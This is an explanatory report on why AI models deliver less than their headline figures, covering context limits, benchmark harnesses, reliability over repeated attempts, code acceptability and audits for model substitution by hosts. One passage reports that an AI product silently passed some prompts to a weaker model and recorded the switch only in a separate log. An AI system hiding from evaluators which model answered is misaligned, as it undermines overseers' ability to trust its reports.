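# Standardized Disclosure of Effective Versus Advertised AI Capabilities

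## What separates an advertised AI capability from an effective one?

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models advertise them partly with headline figures, such as the longest document a model accepts or its best score on a well-known test. A headline figure is a single advertised value for a capability, usually a maximum or a result under favourable conditions. Organisations that use the models often get less than advertised. Buyers of cars and refrigerators have had similar trouble with fuel-economy figures and energy labels, and governments came to prescribe how manufacturers test these products and what they tell customers. Whether AI needs similar rules depends partly on what causes the gap.

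### Developers, hosts and deployers

A hypothetical insurer wants a language model to go through its claim files. A serious injury claim can include years of doctors' letters, scans and bills, and a claims adjuster has to know what is in them. Adjusters spend two to six hours a day reading records, according to *After the Rush to Build* (Lomond, 2026), a sponsored article from SiftMed, which sells software for this work and has a reason to stress the burden. Real insurers do much the same as the hypothetical one. Aviva (2025) gave its life-insurance underwriters a tool that summarises doctors' reports, some more than 90 pages long. The hypothetical insurer's longest files run to 1,500 pages.

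The developer trains the model and publishes claims about it. The host runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. One company can do both. OpenAI developed GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and sells access to it directly, but customers can also reach it through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. The deployer, here the insurer, uses the system in its own work or products. Insurers have many models to choose from. *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the broker HUB International gave Anthropic's model Claude to more than 20,000 employees, but that US insurers use a mix of models from several suppliers.

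Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of roughly four characters of English per token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model accepts at once. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, and at that rate the insurer's longest file is about 600,000 tokens. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, so by the advertised figure the file fits easily.

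The insurer would look for evidence of quality in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. It would find the scores in launch announcements and in the model card, the developer's description of a model's intended uses, test results and limits.

### Three reasons a headline figure misleads

An accurate headline figure can still mislead. It may be a maximum, the developer may have measured it under favourable conditions, or it may describe a different configuration from the one on sale. Often more than one of these applies. OpenAI touches on all three in the notes under its *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement. It states that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", that they come from its research environment or its programming interface, and that the ChatGPT customers use may give slightly different output.

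**Maximums.** A context window is only an upper limit on input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specification page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000, because the window also has to hold the answer. The deployer's standing instructions and the conversation so far take up more of it. The insurer may first hit a limit on pages. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a single request to its million-token models can include at most 600 images or PDF pages, so a scanned file of 1,500 pages would not fit in one request, even though its text would fill little more than half the window. The insurer could extract the text first, but some of the information in a medical record is in the layout. Lomond's example is a circled pain score of 7 that a model reports as "patient reports ongoing pain".

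Anthropic warns that a model's accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens it accepts grows, an effect known as context rot. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), a paper on how software condenses long inputs, calls the point beyond which this decline is no longer acceptable the "effective context window" and says it is often far below the hard limit. A stricter version, effective context length, is the longest input at which a model's score on a stated task stays above a stated threshold.

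A definition of effective capability has to specify the task. Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, points out that finding one hidden fact in a long text is a separate ability from combining evidence from distant sections, and that a buyer can learn little about the second from a test of the first. A 600,000-token file could therefore be within a model's effective context length for the question "When was the operation?" but far beyond it for "Did the two surgeons disagree about the cause?" Developers are extending effective context length, at least for retrieval. On one retrieval test with inputs of roughly half a million to a million tokens, OpenAI reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

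An advertised score can depend on favourable test conditions. Models are always tested with a harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model that sets which tools it can reach and what it remembers between requests. There is usually also an effort setting, which governs how much the model reasons before it answers. Both can change a score considerably. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its best score was 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9%, the figure OpenAI advertised, with a harness that uses memory features OpenAI built for it. At low effort, the score fell to 17.5% with the standard harness, but with the other it stayed above 96% at every setting. The differences may not be the same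 size for claim files as for puzzle games, but an insurer that reads only the advertised score can't tell whether effort matters in its own set-up.

An advertised capability may not apply to every configuration of a model, because one model name can cover several products. On Anthropic's paid plans, Claude Haiku 5.5 has a context window of one million tokens in the chat application but 500,000 in the Cowork application. Claude Opus 4.8 has 500,000 in chat and one million in the programming tool Claude Code. An insurer that saw "1M" beside Haiku's name and then gave its adjusters Cowork would find that its longest file no longer fits. Software can continue working by summarising earlier material as the window fills, but according to Lomond, an adjuster who takes over a claim after six months may then be reading "a summary of a summary".

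### Stating the conditions

The remedy for all three is to state the test conditions along with the number. A load profile is a written description of those conditions: the kinds of task, the input lengths, the number of simultaneous users, the number of repeats and any deliberate faults. The insurer's profile might include files of 20 to 1,500 pages in the proportions its claims department sees, a third of them scanned. It would have to specify the output, since "summarise the file" could mean a chronology, a short overview or a list of facts to flag. It might also include 200 adjusters working at once, five attempts at every task, and some files with duplicate or missing pages. Effective performance is what a system achieves under stated conditions that resemble its actual use. Raschka similarly advises deployers to start with the range of their actual prompt lengths rather than the advertised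 maximum, then measure quality and delay at several lengths.

The number of simultaneous users can determine whether the system is usable. If all 200 adjusters opened a 600,000-token file at once, their requests would total 120 million tokens. OpenAI caps GPT-6 Astra customers on its "Build" tier at one million tokens a minute, so the last adjuster would wait about two hours. With the same model on the "Grow" tier, which has a cap of 40 million tokens a minute, the wait would be three minutes.

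Effective performance therefore depends on the set-up and the load as well as the model. A motor insurer with ten-page files would get a different figure from the same product. If developers are to publish one figure, or a handful, somebody has to choose the load.

### Representativeness and repeatability

Car testing shows why that choice is hard. In a laboratory fuel test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds at a set temperature. Another laboratory can run the same schedule a month later and get nearly the same result, so the test has high repeatability, which is how closely repeated tests of the same product agree. But real drivers don't follow the schedule, and they also face hills, headwinds and cold mornings, and carry roof boxes. A test on public roads would have higher representativeness, which is how closely test conditions match real use.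 However, its results would vary with the traffic and weather, and a manufacturer could blame those conditions for a poor result. Making a test more like real driving tends to make its results harder to reproduce and compare.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how to test models on ARC-AGI-3. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old history instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but its complaint is reasonable, because a player who forgets every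 plan after each move will struggle to learn a game. ARC Prize argues that the uniform harness makes the comparison fair because it tests every developer's model through the same minimal interface. The foundation now reports both results because it considers them answers to different questions.

Neither figure is enough to answer the insurer's question. OpenAI's settings are representative of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but they are representative of a deployer's system only if the deployer builds it the same way. Deployers can build differently, since OpenAI still lets customers reach GPT-6 Astra through an older interface that it advises them not to use. Tests under "realistic" conditions can therefore overstate or understate a product's capabilities, depending on whose conditions the tester reproduces.

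### What the deployer cannot see

The developer has a large advantage over the deployer because it knows what lengths of text it trained the model on, which settings it tried before picking the score to advertise, and which results it left out. The deployer sees only the documentation and the answers. Even specialists can struggle to find out what they are testing. When outside organisations evaluated Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, safety filters in Anthropic's own applications passed some prompts, including ones about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to work out which model had replied. An insurer with medical files has good reason to care which model replied,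 but probably has nobody on staff who would think to check the logs.

A deployer knows its own data better than the developer does. An insurer, for example, has claim files that the developer has never seen. A developer can test under a standard load but not under every customer's load, so published figures could reduce a deployer's own testing but not replace it.

Testing models on long inputs is expensive. OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra is $10 per million input tokens, which doubles for requests above 272,000 tokens, so reading a 600,000-token file once costs $12. Reading 1,000 such files costs $12,000, excluding output, or half that with slower batch processing. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a study of what models forget when software condenses a long conversation, reports that one experiment at 220,000 tokens cost about $800 on the small model GPT-5.4-mini. The study's budget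 did not allow tests of models with million-token windows, and at 320,000 tokens, 80% of the small model's stated window, OpenAI's service consistently returned errors. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) left out two leading models because cheaper accounts capped the input below the advertised million tokens and accounts with fuller access were beyond its budget. Anthropic has since made the full window the default on its million-token models.

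The people needed for testing probably cost more than the computing. To score the model's summaries, someone has to know what the files really contain. If an experienced adjuster needs three hours for a long file, an answer key for 1,000 of them takes 3,000 hours, about a year and a half of one person's working time. Aviva reported testing its tool for eighteen months, including a live trial of 1,000 cases, before releasing it, and tested it again before extending it to critical illness cover (Aviva, 2026). A company with 25 million customers can afford this, but a small insurer may not be able to, and it can't learn much from Aviva's work because the 2025 announcement gives no error rate. Test results also go out of date. Lomond notes that new models now arrive within weeks of each other, and someone has to try each one on the insurer's own files.

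### The policy question

Each deployer that runs its own tests has to rediscover much of what the developer already knows or could find out once for everyone. There are four main positions on whether developers should therefore have to report effective performance, measured by a standard procedure, alongside their headline figures.

One option is to leave disclosure to the market. The insurer would ask for evidence, run a trial, and buy from another vendor if the product fell short. Independent testers would sell or publish comparisons.

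Another is a voluntary standard. An industry or standards body would write the load profiles and the test procedure, and developers could choose whether to use them. The insurer might then prefer suppliers that used them.

The law could also require developers to disclose performance only for the capabilities they advertise. A company that promoted a million-token context window, for example, would have to publish, next to that claim, how well the model performs on stated tasks at that length.

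A general duty would go furthest by requiring every developer within the law's scope to test its models under the standard loads and publish the results, regardless of what it advertises.

Every answer except the first requires someone to write a test procedure that is hard to game and close enough to real use for its results to be useful. That effort makes no sense if the gap between advertised and effective capabilities is small.

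## How much performance do AI systems lose outside the headline test?

How much performance AI systems lose depends on how the job differs from the test. In late 2026, the best models lose little when finding one fact in a long document, and their answers to simple questions vary less between attempts than those of slightly older models. They lose much more when combining or updating information scattered through a long text. Software projects would also reject much of the AI-written code that passes automatic tests. Many published measurements are of models that developers have since replaced, so the age of a result matters almost as much as its size.

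### How to compute an effective context length

A model's effective context length depends heavily on the accuracy threshold. Suppose a tester runs one task at increasing input lengths, and a model with a million-token window answers 97% of questions correctly at 8,000 tokens, 93% at 64,000, 88% at 128,000, 79% at 256,000 and 60% at 512,000. Its effective context length is 128,000 tokens if the tester requires 85% accuracy, 256,000 if 75% is enough, and perhaps only 8,000 if any measurable decline counts as failure.

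Researchers have set the threshold for effective length in different ways. *Needle Threading* (2024) used a fixed score. Its single-fact test used the worst position for the fact, since a model's success can also depend on where the fact sits in the text, and it found most models far below their advertised limits. *AI-native Memory* (2024) used the longest input at which a model still beats a strong baseline. By that standard, GPT-4 had an effective length of 64,000 tokens and the Chinese model ChatGLM had 4,000, though both were advertised at 128,000. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) advises naming the task, metric, threshold, hardware and serving software in any statement about long inputs.

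The most extreme figures come from *Context Is What You Need* (Paulsen, 2025; revised April 2026). Paulsen defines the effective context window as ending where performance starts to degrade measurably. Eleven models, none newer than GPT-5, answered questions about a list of invented people and the coloured objects each owned, such as 19 red balloons. The models had to count one person's objects, the objects of one colour or type, or all the objects, or give the counts sorted by owner's name. Paulsen lengthened the list until the models failed. Every model's effective window was shorter than advertised, some by more than 99%. A few models failed at 100 tokens, about ten lines of the list, and most had declined severely by 1,000.

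These results don't mean that a million-token model can read only a page, because longer lists also required more arithmetic, for which a deployer would normally give the model a calculator. All the models did far better on the simple lookup question. The more durable finding is that the ranking changed with the question. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, was among the best at finding and adding up several entries but among the worst at looking up a single one.

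Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried to separate the effect of input length from that of task difficulty. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that the model reads less, so it gains if customers believe that models handle long inputs badly. But the design is careful, and Chroma published its code. In the main experiments, Chroma kept the question and answer the same and varied only the amount of surrounding text, across 18 models, eight input lengths and eleven positions for the answer. Performance fell with length in every experiment. It fell faster when the question and answer were less alike in meaning, which is common when people don't know the exact wording of what they are looking for.

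Chroma also planted sentences that nearly answered the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a planted sentence might give a college professor's advice instead. One such sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A serious injury claim contains many sentences that nearly answer a question, because it involves several surgeons, several operations and the same symptom on different dates. The hypothetical insurer should therefore expect accuracy closer to that in Chroma's harder conditions than in its easier ones.

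### Long inputs in 2026

Retrieval has improved greatly since those tests. OpenAI reports a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on inputs of up to a million tokens, and outside researchers see the same trend. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), an October study of 30 models, found that the leading commercial ones scored almost full marks on recall at 512,000 tokens. These included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not the newest models.

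The same models did badly on tasks where the answer appears nowhere in the text and the model has to work it out from the whole. One task describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, then a very long series of swaps, and asks where the balls on one table ended up. A patient person could get every answer right using pencil and paper. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models often did no better than a simple guess on this task and on two similar ones, about piles of coins and a list of market orders. Across a selection of models, some scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

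Tracking a claim's reserve, the money an insurer sets aside to pay it, is similar to the cup game, as is tracking a patient's medication, because either may change thirty times. However, Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code and limited how much they could reason. If the records are tidy enough for a program to read, a deployer could probably recover much of the loss by letting the model write a short program that applies the changes in order.

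A long text is also harder to search when it contains many almost-right answers. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) gave models about 128,000 tokens of random words and asked for every run of five adjacent words that fitted a pattern of letters. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 99% of the time and GPT-5.4 93%. Altering a quarter of the words so that each fitted one part of the pattern, without lengthening the text, lowered the scores to 7% and 5%.

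In a related task, where the model had to find five words in alphabetical order, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1% when eight almost-alphabetical decoys were scattered through the text and 98% when they were next to the answer. The test's output limit caused some of the failures. On the version without decoys, GPT-5.4 rose from 62% to 92% when Jain and Velingker let it write up to 128,000 tokens instead of 16,000. A published effective context length would therefore need to state the task, how cluttered the text was, and the output limit.

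Newer models lose less on harder tasks too. In the GraphWalks benchmark, a model reads a long list of links in a network and must find which points can be reached from a starting point. Agentpedia, a website that relays figures from Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens of input and 68.1 with a million. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 and 79.4. The loss from the longer input shrank from about 18 points to 12, and part of the remaining loss comes from the larger network, which takes more work to search.

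Other models can lose accuracy on documents that few buyers would consider long. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, alongside DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. On one set of documents, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% at around 20,000 tokens, or roughly 50 pages. The other two models also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens. In a separate test, all three used evidence in the middle of the text least, whereas Chroma had found in its experiment that position hardly mattered. A test that always puts the answer near the beginning or end could miss this weakness.

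Deployers can sometimes avoid long inputs. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that leading models lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when software frequently condensed the material to keep the input short. The paper questions whether models need long context windows at all. However, an insurer that needs the exact wording of an old doctor's note would still have to check that the software kept it.

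### Repeated attempts

Even at a fixed length, an average score doesn't show how a system's failures are distributed. Suppose the insurer's system answers 90% of test questions correctly, and the insurer asks each question five times. If every attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, all-runs success (the share of questions answered correctly all five times) is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the system fails only the same tenth of the questions every time, all-runs success is 90%. A system that always answers 80% of the questions correctly and has an independent 50% chance on each attempt at the rest would also average 90%, but its all-runs success would be about 81%.

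More generally, if p is the success rate on a particular task, the chance of succeeding on all of k independent attempts is pᵏ. All-runs success is the average of pᵏ over the tasks. The usual headline score is the average of p, which is the same for all three systems.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to proposed US government guidance on testing, argues that fixed failures are easier to manage because a deployer can identify them and plan around them. The insurer might find that its system always misreads handwritten notes and send those to a person. But random failures can be easier to detect, because the insurer can expose many of them by running the same request twice and comparing the answers, a check that misses any mistake the system makes every time.

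The error rate a deployer should expect from a single use depends on average success, not all-runs success. If the insurer summarises each file once, a system with a 90% average will summarise about 90% of them correctly, however its failures are distributed. Consistency matters more when several adjusters ask the same question and act on the answers, or when one process has many steps. In Paulsen's example, three AI agents in a chain, each with a 70% success rate, together succeed only 34% of the time.

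In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An early round covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, and the conference version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted each of 165 general-assistant tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times. The researchers also reworded every request in five ways, changed data formats and made the agents' tools fail at random.

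The researchers computed twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Outcome consistency, for example, is (2p − 1)² averaged over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. Over five attempts at a task, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Consistent failure scores as high as consistent success because the researchers wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

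Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. The overall reliability score improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents still performed well when a tool failed, but many did worse when a request was rephrased, for instance from cancelling a subscription to ending a plan. The latest models handled rephrasing modestly better. They also became better at estimating how often they were right overall, but not always at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

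The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so it can't establish how reliable agents are in general. It also shows how a faulty test can create a false performance gap. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. When they restored the faulty tasks for comparison, accuracy fell and the agents looked more overconfident, because errors in the answer key caused some correct work to be marked wrong.

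### Simple questions, asked sixteen times

Newer models do better on short, self-contained questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a November study by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly on four attempts each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 86% on the strictest measure.

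| Model | One attempt | Same question, four attempts all correct | Four variants, all sixteen attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra loses almost nothing from repetition alone. If its 2.2% of errors fell at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does so 92.4% of the time, which means that it mostly fails on the same few questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a much cheaper model, loses 16 points when it has to repeat a single question. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed on every attempt and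 half from questions that it failed only sometimes. The gap is closing quickly, since the strict score rose by 9 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and by 24 between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

The absolute figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, less than the best models did in one attempt, and the testers were not asked to answer sixteen times. The exam is therefore better for comparing models with one another than for showing that AI is less dependable than people.

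The image results may be the most useful to the insurer. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On the strict measure, the nine highest-ranked models scored 83% to 97% on text-only questions but 64% to 89% on questions with pictures. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. If a third of the insurer's files are scans, a text-only score will probably overstate the product's performance.

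### A sepsis model in a new hospital

A system can also lose performance because the people and records it is used on differ from those in the developer's test. The best-known case predates today's language models. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-record software to many US hospitals, sold them a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

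*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's model across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. At the alert setting studied, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. That is a fair point about how to use the product, but it also means the advertised figure described a model that hospitals would first have to adjust.

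Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) examined the original version and suggests one reason the advertised figure was so high. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time across predictions from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected an infection. Hospitals could not have known from a single number that the model was less accurate early on, when its predictions would have been most useful.

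### Code that passes and code that people accept

Automatic scoring can miss much of what makes work usable. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but when METR's staff read the passing code, they judged none of it ready to use as it stood. Typical faults included missing documentation and too few tests of the new code.

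METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems that scores solutions by running tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions for three of the projects it covers. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. That figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, which METR measured by also showing them human-written solutions the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, so a round of feedback might close some of the gap without a better model.

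Recent models have improved on tests of acceptability but still score far below the maximum. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades whether a maintainer would accept a change. According to jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, which collects scores from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 13.4% on FrontierCode's Diamond set, while Claude Fable 5 scored 95% and 29.3%. The two benchmarks use different problems, so acceptability can't explain the whole gap, and contamination may have raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, the older of the two. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a new version, FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in its comparison.

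The insurer could face the same problem with a summary that contains every fact on the answer key but in an order no adjuster can follow. The summary would get full marks on a test that checks only for the facts, but the adjuster would still have to rewrite it.

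## Do hosted AI services deliver the model that was advertised?

Established hosts mostly seem to run the model they name, but their versions can behave measurably differently from the developer's. Small resellers are a bigger risk.

### Why one model behaves differently on different hosts

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Some developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, publish the weights, and any company with enough chips can then host the model. Others keep the weights private and sell access themselves or through large cloud companies. Resellers, also called relays, pass customers' requests to one of these services. An endpoint is an address at which a host offers a model.

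A host can cut its costs by quantizing the model, which means storing the weights with less numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits, so it needs fewer chips. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each next token, and one different token early on can lead to a different answer. This can reduce quality, though the loss is sometimes negligible.

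A host's settings also affect how the model behaves. Hosts choose a default temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token, and some discourage the model from repeating words. They may format requests with a different template from the developer's, or add a hidden system prompt (standing instructions) before the customer's text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, looked for such changes at 75 endpoints on the model marketplace OpenRouter. They compared the number of tokens each host counted in a message with the number the official template should have produced. The two didn't match at 44% of the endpoints.

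Software faults and unannounced updates can also change the answers. Finally, a host may send some or all requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one, a practice called substitution.

Most of these causes are ordinary engineering, and only substitution plainly denies customers what they paid for. Quantization is harder to classify. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye et al., 2025) treats an undisclosed 4-bit copy as something an audit should catch. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, includes compressed copies among the legitimate ways to run a model. The hypothetical insurer should care less about how quantization is classified than about how well the endpoint reads claim files, since a badly chosen system prompt could do more harm than mild compression.

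### How an audit compares two endpoints

An outside auditor can't inspect the host's machines, so it compares the hosted model's answers with those of a trusted reference. The reference can be the auditor's own copy of the published weights or, for a private model, the developer's official service. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so even two identical copies rarely give the same long answer. The auditor therefore asks both models the same questions many times and tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

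Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared endpoint answers with reference answers by having each model continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia about ten times each. Their measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. Suppose two reference answers match at 30 positions on average, as do two endpoint answers, but an endpoint answer and a reference answer match at only 20. The gap is 30 + 30 − (2 × 20) = 20. If both sets came from the same model, the cross-matches would also average 30 and the gap would be about zero. The auditor compares the reference with itself many times to find out how large a gap chance can produce. It flags the endpoint only if its gap is larger than, say, 99% of those.

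Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had compressed or otherwise altered. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, it caught 77.4% of the alterations in the median case. They then audited 31 endpoints where nine companies offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision as genuine. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The false-alarm rate for this audit was 1%, so less than one false alarm would be expected among the 31 endpoints.

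Perplexity failed every test, and several Amazon Bedrock endpoints were also flagged. Microsoft Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed all their tests. Liang co-founded Together AI, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But distance doesn't measure quality. On a programming benchmark, it explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints, so an endpoint could fail the audit and still write code as well as the original.

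### When honest hosts look guilty

Later work suggests that a failed audit does not always mean the model's weights have changed. Wang and colleagues kept the weights of five models the same and added only a system prompt: a single space, a short stock phrase or a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The test from Gao and colleagues raised a false alarm in 10 of 15 cases, including three of the five in which the prompt was a single space.

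The test from Zhu and colleagues did so in 8 of 15. It takes one answer from the endpoint and ranks it among many reference answers to the same question by how predictable its wording is under the reference model. If the endpoint is genuine, its answers are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. A cluster at one end suggests a different model, but an added system prompt can also produce one.

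Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also tried Gao and colleagues' test under changed prompts and settings in *KBF*, and it raised false alarms in 29 of 30 trials. Both groups were promoting rival methods, but they reached the same result independently. Some of the eleven Llama endpoints may therefore have had an added prompt rather than different weights. Gao and colleagues claimed only that the answers differed.

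Audits can also wrongly flag the developer's own service. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, seems to use a setting that discourages repeated words at its endpoint. When Mei and colleagues left such settings out of their list of legitimate ones, their audit wrongly flagged that endpoint 27% of the time.

In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked models for random numbers, which each model produces with its own biases. They compared pairs of hosts offering the same open model and could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to precision and low-level software. If nearly every pair of hosts differs, a difference alone is poor evidence of fraud.

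### Audits in 2026

Newer audits look for traits that prompts and settings rarely change. Wang and colleagues offer the model several equivalent tools, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and record which one it picks. Fang and colleagues ask for obscure numerical facts that a model barely knows. A model often repeats the same answer to such questions, right or wrong, and other models give a different one. Mei and colleagues measure how unlikely each answer would be from the advertised model, adjust for shifts that affect all the answers, and count the answers that still look unusual.

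| Audit | Substitutions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 630 of 630 pairs of different models | 0 of 36 with nothing changed; 1 of 15 with added system prompts |
| Fang and colleagues | 155 of 155 | 0 of 16 with nothing changed; 0 of 30 with changed prompts and settings |
| Mei and colleagues | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with a tenth of requests going to another model | At most 6.9% at any of 26 endpoints |
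| Zhang and colleagues | 85% on average, with 30% of requests going to another model | 1.7% |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because detecting a complete swap is much easier than detecting an occasional one. Zhang and colleagues' 85% also excludes 54 model pairs, out of 272, that their method could hardly tell apart. Mei and colleagues used the hosts' documentation and a short test to class their 26 endpoints as honest, without seeing the machines. Fang and colleagues later ran 28 more same-model tests, again without a false alarm, but the combined 44 clean results are still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

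When few hosts cheat, even an audit with a low false-alarm rate can flag more honest endpoints than dishonest ones. If 5 endpoints in 100 substitute another model, and an audit catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%, it will flag on average 4.5 dishonest endpoints and 4.75 honest ones. A deployer should treat a flag as a reason to question the host, not as proof of substitution.

Whether buyers get the advertised model depends heavily on the seller. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's own service, and all nine matched. Seven of nine endpoints for open models passed.

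Relays did worse, with Fang and colleagues flagging 7 of 28 endpoints on six relay platforms. Six of the seven were for Claude models, and two were borderline. At the worst endpoint, 48% of the answers disagreed with the reference, whose own answers disagreed with each other only 4% of the time. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the cheaper tier failed on five and the more expensive tier on one. Fang and colleagues say that identifying the causes would require more evidence.

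An earlier survey of relays, *Real Money, Fake Models*, had more alarming results. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, 45.8% of 24 endpoints failed an identity check, and one that advertised GPT-5 appeared to run GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. The 45.8% figure may be too high, because the survey relied mainly on the identification tool LLMmap, which wrongly reported a mismatch in 5 of 16 tests that Fang and colleagues ran on identical models.

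Ordinary deployers can afford to run audits. Once the question set exists, Fang and colleagues' audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, so running it weekly would cost about $35 a year.

### Faults in the developer's own service

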